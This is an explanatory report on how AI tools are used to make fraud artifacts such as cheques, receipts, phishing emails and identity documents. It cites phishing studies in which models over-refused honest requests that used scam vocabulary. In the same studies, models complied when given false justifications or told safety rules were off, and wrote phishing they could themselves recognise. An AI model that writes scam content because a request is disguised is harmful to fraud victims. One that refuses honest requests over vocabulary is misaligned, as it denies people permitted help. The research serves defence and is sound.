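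Some expense fraud involves no AI. Dagens PS's *Arméchef förfalskade kvitton för 83 000 kronor* describes a former Norwegian army chief who admitted gross fraud and forgery over a trip to Orlando. According to the indictment, he took his family along and used Adobe software to delete their names from the flight tickets and accommodation records, to make it look as if he had travelled alone on duty. He also changed the number of guests in a rented flat and claimed $250 for refreshments nobody had consumed. The army paid him 82,393 kroner. Checking the branding or his presence in Florida would have supported his story, because the airline was real and he had made the trip. An employee found the altered papers by chance.

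### The cheque that nobody cashed

On 22 April 2026, an X user called Shirish posted a picture of a ₹69,000 cheque made out to himself from UCO Bank, an Indian state-owned bank. He said he had made it with ChatGPT's new image model and added, "we are so cooked". Zee News' *AI ने चुटकी बजाते ही बना डाला सरकारी बैंक का चेक* reproduces the dated post. Hindustan Times' *AI-generated pic of cheque for ₹69,000 sparks fraud concerns* reports that the picture included an account number, branch details, and the line of machine-readable characters at the foot of a cheque.

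The post alarmed many people, but there was no report that anyone had tried to cash the cheque. LiveMint's *‘We are finished’* says the outlet had not independently verified the user's claims. The OECD entry *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* classifies the event as a hazard instead of an incident because no harm had occurred, though an AI system wrote that assessment.

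Several users replied that a bank would reject the cheque. One pointed out that Indian cheques need a "VOID" mark in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, which an image model can't supply. The mark protects a bank that handles the paper, but it offers less protection where customers deposit cheques by sending a photo, as Debevoise says banks now allow, because nobody checks the original under ultraviolet light. The bank then has to rely on checking that the account exists and that its holder authorised the payment.

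A private seller has neither of these checks. Someone who sends a picture of a completed cheque as proof that payment is on its way may persuade the seller to hand over a car or a phone before any bank sees the cheque. The OECD entry lists private transactions as a remaining risk, and Zee News reports the same worry among users. The cheque could therefore have been good enough to cheat a stranger even if it was useless for robbing UCO Bank, but the public reports describe no victim of either kind.

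## Emails, messages and other ordinary correspondence

Passports and branded invoices name an issuer, so a reviewer can at least ask whether the user has any right to speak for it. An ordinary email often names only its apparent author. A skilled fraudster tries to use the same words an honest sender would, so their emails can be identical.

### A notice of new payment details

Suppose Tom receives this email from the joinery firm that fitted his kitchen: "Hi Tom, we've changed banks. Please use the account below for the March invoice. Thanks, Helen." A sort code and account number follow.

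Whether the email is fraudulent depends on who sent it, whose account it gives, and whether Tom owes the money. The same words fit at least four situations:

| What is happening | Who sent the email | Whose account it gives | Does Tom owe the money? | Is it fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has changed banks | Helen | The firm's | Yes | No |
| A criminal has taken over Helen's mailbox | The criminal | An accomplice's | Yes | Yes |
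| Helen is stealing from her employer | Helen | Her own | Yes | Yes |
| The firm is charging for work it never did | Helen | The firm's | No | Yes |

Nobody can tell these situations apart by reading the email, because its text is the same in all four. Tom can check facts outside the email, but each fraud needs a different check. If a criminal has taken over Helen's mailbox, phoning her will expose the fraud. If Helen is the thief, she will confirm the new account, so Tom would have to ask someone else at the firm. If the firm is charging for work it never did, everyone there may confirm the account, so Tom has to know that the work wasn't done to detect the fraud.

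An AI system that drafts the email can't make any of these checks. The request may not reveal a fraud either, since a criminal can ask for a polite notice about a change of bank just as Helen would.

The email's topic is some evidence of fraud, because honest firms seldom change banks. Suppose that 2,000 of the 979,000 requests for correspondence in the earlier invented population are for notices like this one, and that 40 of those 2,000 are fraudulent. The probability of fraud is then 2%, compared with 0.1% for correspondence in general. But if a fraud does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the provider should refuse only if refusing prevents at least 49% of the harm from these frauds. Refusing probably prevents very little of it, since a fraudster can easily write a three-sentence email without help.

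### From password requests to friendly greetings

Some messages reveal much more than Helen's. An email that appears to come from a bank and asks for the customer's password is almost as suspicious as a home-made passport, because banks don't ask for passwords by email. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to write one, except for phishing simulations in staff training and a few similar uses.

When an email in a bank's name requests a password, the evidence of fraud comes from the combination of the sender and the request. Banks send many genuine emails, and people often ask each other for passwords, such as the one for the office wifi. If the email were only a notice of a new statement, it would reveal little, although a criminal could still include a link to a false login page.

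A text that says "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send £300 to this account today?" is harder to judge, because people do lose their phones and ask their parents for money. The new number, the urgency and the unfamiliar account make fraud more likely, but an honest message could contain all three.

Friendly first messages, such as a text asking whether this is Anna from the tennis club, reveal the least. The sender names no organisation and asks for nothing. They may have typed the wrong number, or they may be starting a romance scam, in which a criminal pretends to be a romantic partner and later asks for money.

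How much an email reveals also affects automatic checks. *PiMRef* (2025) introduces a detector of the same name that compares the identity an email claims with evidence about who sent it. The detector misses some phishing emails that avoid claiming a clear organisational identity. For example, the sender's address can expose an email that falsely claims to come from a bank, but not one from a stranger who says only that her name is Lily.

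### How well AI-written phishing works

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), tested how often people clicked links in such emails. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" but didn't know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25.

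| Group | How the researchers produced the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | They adapted real spam | 12% |
| Human experts | Experts wrote an invitation to a research project | 54% |
| AI alone | An AI tool researched each person online and wrote a personal email | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same tool did the work, and people corrected it where necessary | 56% |

The AI tool gathered accurate and sufficient information about 88% of its targets. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details had made them trust the email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which isn't part of the message text.

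The groups are too small to show that AI and human experts are equally good. For a group of this size, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 71%. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those versions clicked, which implies a rate of about 38% for the other 13. The control emails were barely personalised, so the experiment may show the value of personal details more than the value of AI.

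Clicking on a phishing link also doesn't by itself mean that the victim loses money. The researchers found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the criminal money, so for their economic calculations they borrowed conversion rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing.

While preparing the emails, Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused requests that explicitly mentioned phishing but complied with requests that didn't. They concluded that a high-quality phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. This is slightly too narrow, since the sender's identity and whether the research project exists also matter, but a reader can't determine those from the text either.

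#### A trial with older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, November 2025) reports a related two-part study. Heiding and Lermen first sent 40 test requests to each of six models. Some requests openly asked for phishing, some gave a false justification, some claimed that the safety rules were off, and some didn't mention a criminal purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of these four groups.

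Another AI model judged the answers and counted any phishing content as a failure, even if it came with a warning. This rule is reasonable for requests that openly ask for a scam, but more doubtful for those that mention no criminal purpose, because honest people could send some of them. A model that never failed this part of the test would probably refuse some honest users.

In the second part, the researchers sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta's models, but the numbers are too small to rank them. The trial had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it can't show whether using AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three in a few days, which may have made them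 more careful than usual.

One of the emails was a casual invitation to a free coffee at a charity event. The researchers had stated in their request that the purpose was to scam people, and the model wrote the email anyway. The provider could easily have identified the fraud from the request, but the recipients saw only the invitation.

Heiding and Lermen say that it is generally impossible to tell a message's purpose from its content alone, because malicious and legitimate messages can be identical. They prefer cryptographic checks that prove who sent an email. Such a check would expose a scammer posing as a bank, but not Helen if she gave Tom her own account number, or a romance scammer who writes from a genuine account under an invented name.

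### Models that recognise phishing and write it anyway

Other results seem to contradict this pessimism. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, it caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the click experiment, while Claude caught all of them.

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) report similarly high scores for requests. In April 2026 they published a collection of 70,015 requests, about half of them for phishing websites, emails, text messages or phone scripts. They asked five open models, which anyone can download and run, to classify every request. They then gave 800 requests, 200 for each type of phishing, to those five models and three others to see whether the models would produce usable phishing material.

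| Model | Phishing requests it failed to recognise | Honest requests it called phishing | Email requests that produced usable phishing | Phone script requests that produced usable phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 26.0% | 4% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.0% | 5.4% | 45.5% | 75% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.1% | 6.4% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
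| Phi-3 14B | 0.8% | 20.7% | 89% | 91.5% |

Phi-3 recognised more than 99% of the phishing requests when asked to classify them, but wrote usable phishing emails for 89% of those it was asked to fulfil. Mishra and colleagues call this an "enforcement gap". Their headline figures, detection of phishing intent in up to 96% of cases and compliance with up to 98.5% of requests, come from different models. The 98.5% is for Vicuna 13B, which was not included in the classification.

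The gap matters because it separates two kinds of failure. If a model writes Helen's email for a criminal, it may have had no way to detect the fraud. If it writes an email that it would classify as phishing, the content revealed enough, but the model didn't act on it. A provider can reduce the second kind by checking each request before the model answers. The researchers trained small classifiers to do this, and the best was 98.27% accurate on requests from the same collection.

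The detection scores deserve some caution. The final labels came mostly from a vote among the same five models, so each model's score partly measures how often it agreed with a group that included it. The researchers also told the models to classify a request as phishing whenever its purpose was uncertain. A model that followed this instruction strictly would flag a request for Helen's email unless the user explained its purpose.

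Many of the false alarms involved honest requests about phishing, such as requests for advice on recognising a false web address. The models seem to have reacted to phishing vocabulary, much as models in the *Defensive Refusal Bias* study reacted to hacking vocabulary.

### Why detectors can score well on these tests

A detector can do very well on a collection of phishing emails even if it can't identify the purpose of an ordinary message. Suppose a test contains 1,000 fraudulent emails, of which 900 ask for a password and 100 resemble Helen's notice, and 1,000 honest emails that never ask for a password. A program that flags password requests will catch 90% of the frauds with no false alarms, but it will miss every fraudulent notice. If criminals later send equal numbers of both kinds, the same program will catch only 50% of the frauds.

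Real tests contain less obvious versions of the same problem. In Heiding and colleagues' test, AI wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails from the same set of instructions, while the 18 legitimate emails came from the researchers' own inboxes. Claude may have noticed features that the AI-written emails shared. It could also see the sender's address and often cited it as a reason for suspicion, so its score doesn't measure what the text alone reveals.

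Eighteen legitimate emails are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A system that flags 15% of legitimate emails would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. The researchers say that the imbalance limits what they can conclude about filtering ordinary email.

Answers also vary between AI products. *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?* (Bartell, 2026) tested three public chatbots on the same 2,000 human-written emails, six times each. ChatGPT processed all of them but scored them very inconsistently. Copilot processed fewer but was reliable on those. Gemini often returned incomplete or malformed answers. A rule that refuses requests based on a probability can't use an inconsistent score as that probability.

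Tests based on old phishing emails may become less useful as criminals adopt AI. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that AI-written phishing emails were closer in vocabulary to legitimate emails than older phishing emails were. Overlapping vocabulary leaves a detector with fewer clues, though it doesn't make the emails indistinguishable.

#### What evidence outside the text adds

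If much of the evidence lies outside the text, detectors should improve when given more than the text. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray tested this in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* with 23,100 emails: 3,300 originals and six AI-written variants of each. They first gave two models only the subject and body, then added the sender, links and attachment names.

With the extra information, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 13 phishing emails as valid instead of 33, and flagged 215 valid emails as phishing instead of 398. Qwen 2.5 72B, which was more lenient, passed 882 phishing emails as valid instead of 1,190.

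These gains may not carry over fully to real email. Many of the original emails lacked links or attachment names, so an AI model invented them, following rules that gave phishing emails deceptive web addresses and allowed valid emails to use official ones. The added details therefore partly reflected the labels that the tested models had to guess. Real criminals sometimes send email from a supplier's own mailbox, so the sender's address is genuine.

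Even labeling the test messages correctly can be hard. An old public collection listed one of the originals as phishing, but Gemini classified it and all its variants as valid once it was given the extra information. Toth and colleagues therefore investigated and found that the message was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

#### The test that is missing

None of these studies compares fraudulent messages with honest ones that match them in wording. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues came closer in September 2026 with *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. They used ChatGPT to write pairs of emails for a fictional company, one legitimate and one phishing, with a similar tone and the same scenario, such as a payroll adjustment or a shared document. Some legitimate emails contain links or deadlines, so neither proves that an email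 is phishing. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier public collection combined this design with attempts by both people and software to classify the emails.

The two emails in a pair still differ in ways that should help a careful reader, such as a deceptive address or an inappropriate request for personal information. When a pair was too similar, Winokur and colleagues rewrote or regenerated it. This suits a study of how people spot warning signs, but it excludes pairs like the honest and fraudulent versions of Helen's email.

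*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) introduces another collection, with 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. The two groups are meant to be hard to separate by content alone. But 98.4% of the legitimate emails link to the sender's own domain, so a detector can compare the sender's domain with the link's instead. The domains also match in 73 of the phishing emails, because the imagined attacker registered a domain and used it for both. A detector that relies on matching domains would mistake these for legitimate emails.

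If every fraudulent email had a legitimate counterpart with the same text, a detector that reads only the text would have to give both the same score. On equal numbers of each, it could do no better than guessing. It would be useful to know how many real frauds come close to this extreme case, but that can't be measured from the available collections because researchers chose or wrote the emails to be recognisable as phishing.

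### Romance scams and friendly conversation

Many romance scams depend on long stretches of conversation that would be harmless if the sender were sincere. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied "romance-baiting", in which scammers build a romantic or friendly relationship over weeks and then steer the victim towards a false cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job.

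The scam has three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of people and find out who has money and might be receptive. In the "line", they send frequent personal messages to build trust. In the "sinker", senior staff persuade the victim to invest, often after letting them withdraw a small profit. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, where the content of the messages reveals very little.

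To see whether AI could do this work, the researchers asked 22 people to chat for a week with two partners they thought were human, one of whom was an AI agent. Participants reported more trust in the agent, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. The trial was small and did not test whether people would hand over their savings.

The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, Llama Guard 3, Google Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The filters detected 0.0% of them. Such filters mainly detect explicit harms such as hate speech and harassment, and these conversations were friendly and supportive. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag many conversations between real friends.

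A whole relationship reveals more than any single message in it. If someone has never met their new partner, moves to a private messaging app at the partner's suggestion, and then hears about a lucrative investment, the sequence is strong evidence of fraud. But few companies can see all of it. Gressel and colleagues describe workers who move promising targets from social media or dating sites to encrypted apps, partly to avoid detection. An AI provider may see only a request to translate a message such as "Did you sleep well?"

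### One operation with messages and a forged card

Reports of real scams show how criminals combine these messages with more revealing artifacts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a common pattern in which scammers make contact (the "ping"), stir up an emotion (the "zing"), and then ask for money (the "sting"). Messages usually become more revealing as the scam nears the request for money.

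"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating agency. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers and automated systems persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks" and finally demanded a larger payment for invented fees. The scammers' own messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

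Some of the most revealing text was not written for the victims. The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. One user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A provider that looked only at the flirtatious messages would have missed both requests.

In the other case, which OpenAI calls "False Witness", scammers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They posed as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers, and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They offered to recover the money, then asked for fees or deposits in advance. They also claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work, which is a warning sign for anyone who knows that the court tries people for crimes such as genocide.

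Some of the operation's accounts used OpenAI's models to create false lawyer registration records and membership cards, including one for the New York State Bar Association. But the scammers most commonly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Unlike a completed bar association card, which is hard to explain innocently, a translated message about a client's paperwork could come from any law firm with foreign clients.

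As with the fake badge in Romania, nobody knows how many victims would have stopped believing the scammers if there had been no card. OpenAI says the way scammers reach their targets also contributes significantly to their success.

The card could still help a provider identify the other messages. Suppose one translation request in 1,000 serves a fraud, and fraudulent requests are 500 times as likely as honest ones to come from a user who has asked for a forged bar card. A translation request from such a user then has about a 33% chance of being fraudulent, even though its text is no different. This works only if the same account makes both requests. In "False Witness", only some of the accounts created forged credentials, so a scammer who only translated messages might never have produced this clue.

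Sometimes the first clue comes from another company. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its July report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

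## Legitimate uses of documents that look fraudulent

A provider that refuses every request for a completed passport assumes that honest people seldom want one. Film crews, trainers, researchers, teachers, reporters and software designers all have reasons to ask for documents that look forged, but their requests may still be rare. Many of them could also do their work with something less useful to a fraudster than a realistic imitation of a real issuer's document.

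### Who needs them, and how realistic they must be

| Use | Who needs it | How realistic it must be | Does it need a real issuer or brand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film props | Art departments | Convincing for the length of the shot | Only if the story is set somewhere real |
| Stage props | Theatres | Recognisable from the seats | No |
| Training document examiners | Police, border forces, banks | Genuine paper, ink and holograms | Yes |
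| Training staff who check uploaded images | Banks, insurers, expenses teams | As realistic as the fakes they will receive | Usually |
| Datasets for forgery detectors | Researchers, verification companies | Close enough that a detector behaves as it would on real documents | Often |
| Phishing simulations | Employers and the security firms they hire | As convincing as real phishing | Often, if only the employer's own |
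| Teaching | Schools, charities | Legible | Rarely |
| Journalism | Reporters testing a tool or illustrating an article | For a test, as realistic as the tool allows | For a test, yes |
| Interface mock-ups | App designers | Recognisable at a small size | No |

Few of these uses require a real person's details. Phishing simulations are the main exception, because they may address employees by name.

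The most demanding film work requires nearly the same image as a fraud. A thriller set in London, for example, may need a British passport that looks right in close-up. The prop doesn't need a working chip or a barcode that scans, and the character's name is invented, but a picture of it could still satisfy a landlord who checks passports by looking at photos.

Image models are least useful for training people who examine documents by hand. Vinogradov found that the models fail to reproduce the physical traces of printing and engraving, which examiners have to learn to recognise. Official specimens and seized forgeries are better teaching material. But staff who check uploaded photos need to see AI-generated fakes, since they will receive some.

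Reporters sometimes ask for a forgery to test whether a tool will make one. In Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT for a replica of a New Jersey driving licence. The request had to name a real issuer to test whether ChatGPT would forge a real document. ChatGPT refused, but offered a generic identity card with a fictional name and a real New Jersey city, which the reporter didn't find very believable. Readers don't need a usable file, so the outlet can blur or crop the image before publishing it.

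Software developers' needs vary too. A designer who wants a small picture beside an "upload your licence" button can use an invented card. *An Automatic Reader of Identity Documents* (2020) describes software that had to read nine real document types. The developers tested it on 1,000 synthetic photos, which they made by combining scanned layouts with dummy personal data.

### Authorised phishing simulations

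In a phishing simulation, an employer has its security team or a contractor send imitation phishing emails to its staff. People who click usually see a training page instead of losing a password. The emails have to be about as persuasive as a criminal's, because the employer learns little about how staff would respond to a real attack if nobody clicks on a clumsy one. A simulated phishing email can therefore be word for word the same as a real one.

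Unlike a real attack, a phishing simulation is authorised by the employer. The employer can let a contractor imitate its payroll department, but it can't give permission on behalf of a bank or a courier company. An email from "payroll" often tests the same habits without using anyone else's brand, though it is a poorer test if the fake emails staff receive are mostly delivery notices.

A letter of authorisation is easy to forge, so a dedicated simulation service is a better safeguard. It can restrict emails to addresses at a domain the employer has proved it controls, and insert the links itself. Someone could still copy the text and send it elsewhere, which adds little risk if the text is a plain email but more if the service also produces a copy of a bank's login page.

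### Fake receipts and financial literacy

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator that was much better at text, and users soon posted fake restaurant receipts. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new image generator is really good at faking receipts* describes one that appeared to come from a real San Francisco steakhouse. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told TechCrunch that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" and that fake receipts could help teach people about financial literacy, according to Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts*.

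OpenAI also said that it monitored image generation, acted on violations of its policies, and attached metadata to every image. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, Carrie Marshall accepted that the receipts could illustrate articles or serve as props. She objected that more convincing images were likely to lead to more fraud, and that anyone could export an image without its metadata in one click. TechSpot questioned whether being able to make such receipts was a net benefit.

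It is hard to think of a financial literacy lesson that needs a photorealistic receipt from a real restaurant. Pupils learning to split a bill or track their spending need readable prices and a correct total. A receipt from an invented café works as well, and coffee stains don't help them learn. Teachers can also get real receipts far more easily than real passports. TechRadar found that the 2025 model sometimes got the sums wrong, which made it unreliable for this purpose.

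A lesson on spotting fraud needs a realistic fake, and Daily Dot includes such lessons among the uses it attributes to OpenAI, along with art and advertising. But a receipt from an invented restaurant is usually enough to show pupils a total that doesn't add up or print that looks too clean. Expenses staff might need a real chain's design to compare the fake with a genuine receipt, but they are a much smaller group than people learning to budget.

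The financial literacy defence therefore supports generating receipts in general, but gives little reason to put a real restaurant's name on them. OpenAI's appeal to creative freedom can also cover real names, since an artist might want a real chain's receipt for a satire and an invented name would spoil the joke. Someone who thinks an image tool should draw whatever its users want, unless they use it to deceive, can defend these receipts without the classroom example.

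### How researchers made 837,060 identity documents

Researchers who build forgery detectors have a stronger case for realism. Privacy limits the sharing of real documents, and Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents* that forged ones are scarce and that each fraudster makes them differently.

IDNet (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of 837,060 synthetic images of identity documents, produced with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It covers 20 types of document, from nine US states, Washington DC and ten countries that the researchers class as European. The researchers started with publicly available samples, such as those that state licensing agencies publish, then used an image model to erase the personal details and filled in invented ones. For each type, they made 5,979 unaltered documents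 and six tampered versions of each, with changes such as a swapped portrait or a rewritten date of birth.

The faces came from a collection of AI-generated portraits, and a language model supplied the names and addresses. An invented name can still belong to somebody, but no document shows a real person's face beside their real details. The researchers also printed text such as "For Research Purposes" on the blank templates they showed in their paper.

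Guan and colleagues used the collection to test whether a detector that works on one type of document also works on another. A detector trained on West Virginia licences identified altered text with 100% accuracy on other West Virginia licences, but with only 61% accuracy on Arizona ones. For blended portraits, accuracy fell from 99% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Detectors also did notably worse when the researchers obscured personal details or added noise to protect privacy.

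These precautions protect people whose details might have appeared in the data, but do less for someone who might later be shown a fake licence. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately limited realism in a successor project, *IDSPACE*, by leaving out barcodes that scan. This helps a recipient who scans the barcode, but not one who only glances at a photo. The group publicly released its new documents and source code.

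Research on fraud detectors also creates a need for more realistic imitations. Xie and colleagues found that detectors often classified IDNet documents differently from the documents they were meant to imitate. A bank that tested its software on such images could get a misleading result, so the researchers tuned their new documents until detectors classified them more like the originals. Those originals were mock-ups from an earlier public collection, which leaves some doubt about how well the results apply to documents in circulation.

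The alternative is to test with real people. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 volunteers to upload selfies and photos of their own documents, to see whether commercial identity checks treated demographic groups fairly. Xie and colleagues point out that such a study costs more with every group and document type it covers.

Researchers asked two older OpenAI models to copy a sample identity card as closely as possible, including its security features, but with fictional personal details. A provider that saw only this request would have had good reason to suspect forgery. Both models produced a card, but they changed the design or the fonts too much for the images to be useful in a benchmark.

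### Making a document less useful to fraudsters

A document from a country that doesn't exist can't pass a bank's checks. For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues created 13 card designs in ten languages without copying any official document. They combined invented personal details with real people's faces, taken from research collections and openly licensed photos, because generated faces might bias a detector. They printed 362 cards on plastic, captured each with two phones and an office scanner, then made forgeries by changing faces and text. The organisers of a 2025 detection competition gave the collection to entrants, and *TwoHead-SwinFPN* (2026) describes a detector whose developers obtained it through that competition.

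The drawback is that a detector can't learn the layout of a real passport from an imaginary one. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since their detectors struggled even when moved from one American state's documents to another's. Korshunov and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested four existing detectors, set to let through 10% of the forgeries in one part of the collection. On the test cards, which included new designs, the detectors let through 4% to 8% of the forgeries but rejected 48% to 93% of the genuine cards.

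A film may have to change its story if its prop documents come from an invented country. An invented issuer also doesn't always make a document harmless. The scammers in OpenAI's "False Witness" case posed as law firms that didn't exist, and a letterhead from one of those firms could still impress a victim who didn't look it up.

The word "specimen" printed across a page is harmless in a classroom or a mock-up, but it makes the document unusable in a film close-up. It can also spoil the data used to train a fraud detector. If the genuine examples carry the mark and the forgeries don't, the detector can score perfectly by looking for the mark, but it will then fail at a bank, because customers' passports don't have one.

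Erasing the "specimen" mark causes a different problem. Korshunov and colleagues describe a widely used collection whose creators digitally removed the word from 50 sample documents. Later researchers built on these images and treated them as untouched originals. The supposedly genuine documents therefore contain traces of editing, which mislead a detector trained on them about what editing looks like.

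A journalist can show half a licence, an app designer can show a corner of one, and researchers can also use fragments. Das and colleagues describe a collection of 48,400 small patches from real Spanish identity documents belonging to 30 people, the only public collection in their survey made from real documents. The patches preserve genuine printing, which mock-ups lack, but a detector given only patches can't check whether the layout is right or the date of birth matches the machine-readable lines. A chatbot that supplied separate parts on request would also be easy to exploit, since the user could join them.

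**Access for verified organisations** is the only one of the four measures that lets people work with complete, realistic documents. Das and colleagues report that a detector sorted 20,448 real Canadian identity documents and found 276 frauds, 222 of which existing systems had missed. Public mock-ups could hardly have produced that result. The organisers of the 2025 competition also used a private set of 20,000 real documents to score entries.

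But outsiders can't check findings that rest on private data, which Das and colleagues consider a serious weakness of the field. They suggest secure facilities with controlled access, audit logs and limits on redistribution. Verification by an AI provider would work much better for a bank or a film studio than for a student director or a freelance designer, who may have no organisation to vouch for them.

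### How American law separates pictures of money from counterfeits

Magazines, museums and film studios have long wanted pictures of banknotes, and American law has had to allow these without allowing counterfeits. Congress at first decided which pictures to allow partly by their purpose. A 1958 law permitted black-and-white illustrations of paper money for "educational, historical, and newsworthy purposes", according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Someone therefore had to decide which purposes qualified.

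In 1984, in *Regan v. Time*, the Supreme Court held that part of this law unconstitutionally restricted free speech. The Treasury then began permitting reproductions for any purpose if they met certain requirements, according to *U.S. And Foreign Currency Reproductions*, a post on a sign-makers' forum.

The current conditions for colour pictures appear in the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Image Use*:

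- Each dimension must be less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times that of the real note.
- The picture must be one-sided.
- Whoever makes it must destroy the plates and delete the files after their final use.

A dollar bill is about 6.14 inches long, so a picture of a whole one, whether in colour or black and white, must be shorter than 4.6 inches or longer than 9.2. Film-makers may show money on screen, but they need permission to make prints from the film unless the prints qualify as permitted illustrations, according to FindLaw's *Printing and filming of United States and foreign obligations and securities*.

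The rules on size and sides work because a counterfeiter has to hand over something that feels like money. A textbook can use a nine-and-a-half-inch banknote with a blank back, which would be useless in a shop. Anyone can check the size with a ruler, without asking who made the note or why. The rules do stop a film crew from using full-size, two-sided notes for an actor to throw in the air, but most people who need a picture of money can work within them.

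These limits would do little to prevent misuse of passport images. A picture of a passport has no fixed size on a screen, a fraudster normally needs only one side, and the recipient may accept a black-and-white scan. A comparable rule would have to require a change to something the recipient relies on, such as the issuer's name, or a mark through the portrait and text that cropping can't remove.

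The rule about deleting files would be even harder to enforce for AI images, because the provider can't see what a user keeps. American law already treats electronic copies of money separately. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, these copies require authorisation from the Treasury Secretary, who must set up a system that doesn't unfairly restrict businesses, hobbyists and the press.

Federal law prohibits counterfeit money, and the Bureau warns that it also prohibits business cards and advertisements made to look like US currency, even though few people would try to spend them.

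### Many uses, possibly few requests

The number of honest uses is a poor guide to the probability of fraud. In the invented population used earlier, 600 passport requests were fraudulent and 400 were honest. If the 400 came from eight kinds of user, with 50 requests from each, adding a ninth kind with another 50 would lower the probability of fraud only from 60% to 57%. But if film students made another 10,000 requests for a use already on the list, the probability would fall to about 5%.

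Demand for synthetic documents doesn't show how many people ask AI systems for them. Xie and colleagues report more than 11,000 downloads of IDNet, but this total counts each of its eight parts separately. If everyone downloaded all eight, that would be about 1,400 complete copies. People who have a copy also have less need to generate new documents.

Guan and colleagues made all 837,060 images by running an image model on their own server and using ChatGPT to produce lists of names and addresses. They never asked a chatbot for a licence, so a provider that counted requests for identity documents would have missed the whole project. Such a provider might also miss a film studio that has its own graphic designers.

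No AI provider appears to have published how many requests for passports, branded receipts or phishing emails come from people with honest purposes. Counting users who mention a film or a training course would measure only stated purposes, which may be false. A provider could learn somewhat more by offering everyone a version with an invented issuer and recording who accepts. A teacher would probably accept a receipt from an imaginary café, while someone cheating on expenses would have little use for it. Refusals would still be ambiguous, because a director whose story takes place in London or a security team that needs to imitate a particular bank might also decline.

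## How AI providers' rules and filters treat the two ends

AI providers write their rules without knowing how many honest people want documents that look forged. Their usage policies can prohibit a purpose, such as running a scam, or an artifact, such as a fake driving licence. A filter can look for a driving licence, but it usually has to infer the purpose.

### What the usage policies prohibit

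Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all prohibit fraud, but only Anthropic's fraud rules mention forged documents. These are the clauses that matter most for fraud artifacts:

| Provider | What the clause prohibits | Purpose or artifact? | What a filter could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Content for fraud, scams, phishing or social engineering, including websites that mimic real ones | Purpose, apart from the imitation websites | A purpose the user has stated, or a copied web page |
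| Anthropic | Creating, buying or selling falsified documents, including fake IDs, government documents, and financial or employment records | Artifact | Whether the output looks like such a document |
| OpenAI | Deceit, fraud, scams, spam or impersonation | Purpose | A stated purpose, or suspicious activity across an account |
| OpenAI | Using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic | Artifact, combined with a lack of consent | Whether the image shows a recognisable person, but not whether they agreed |
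| Google | Frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | Purpose | A stated purpose, or suspicious activity across an account |
| Google | Content that facilitates phishing | Purpose | Telling combinations, such as a bank's name and a request for a password |
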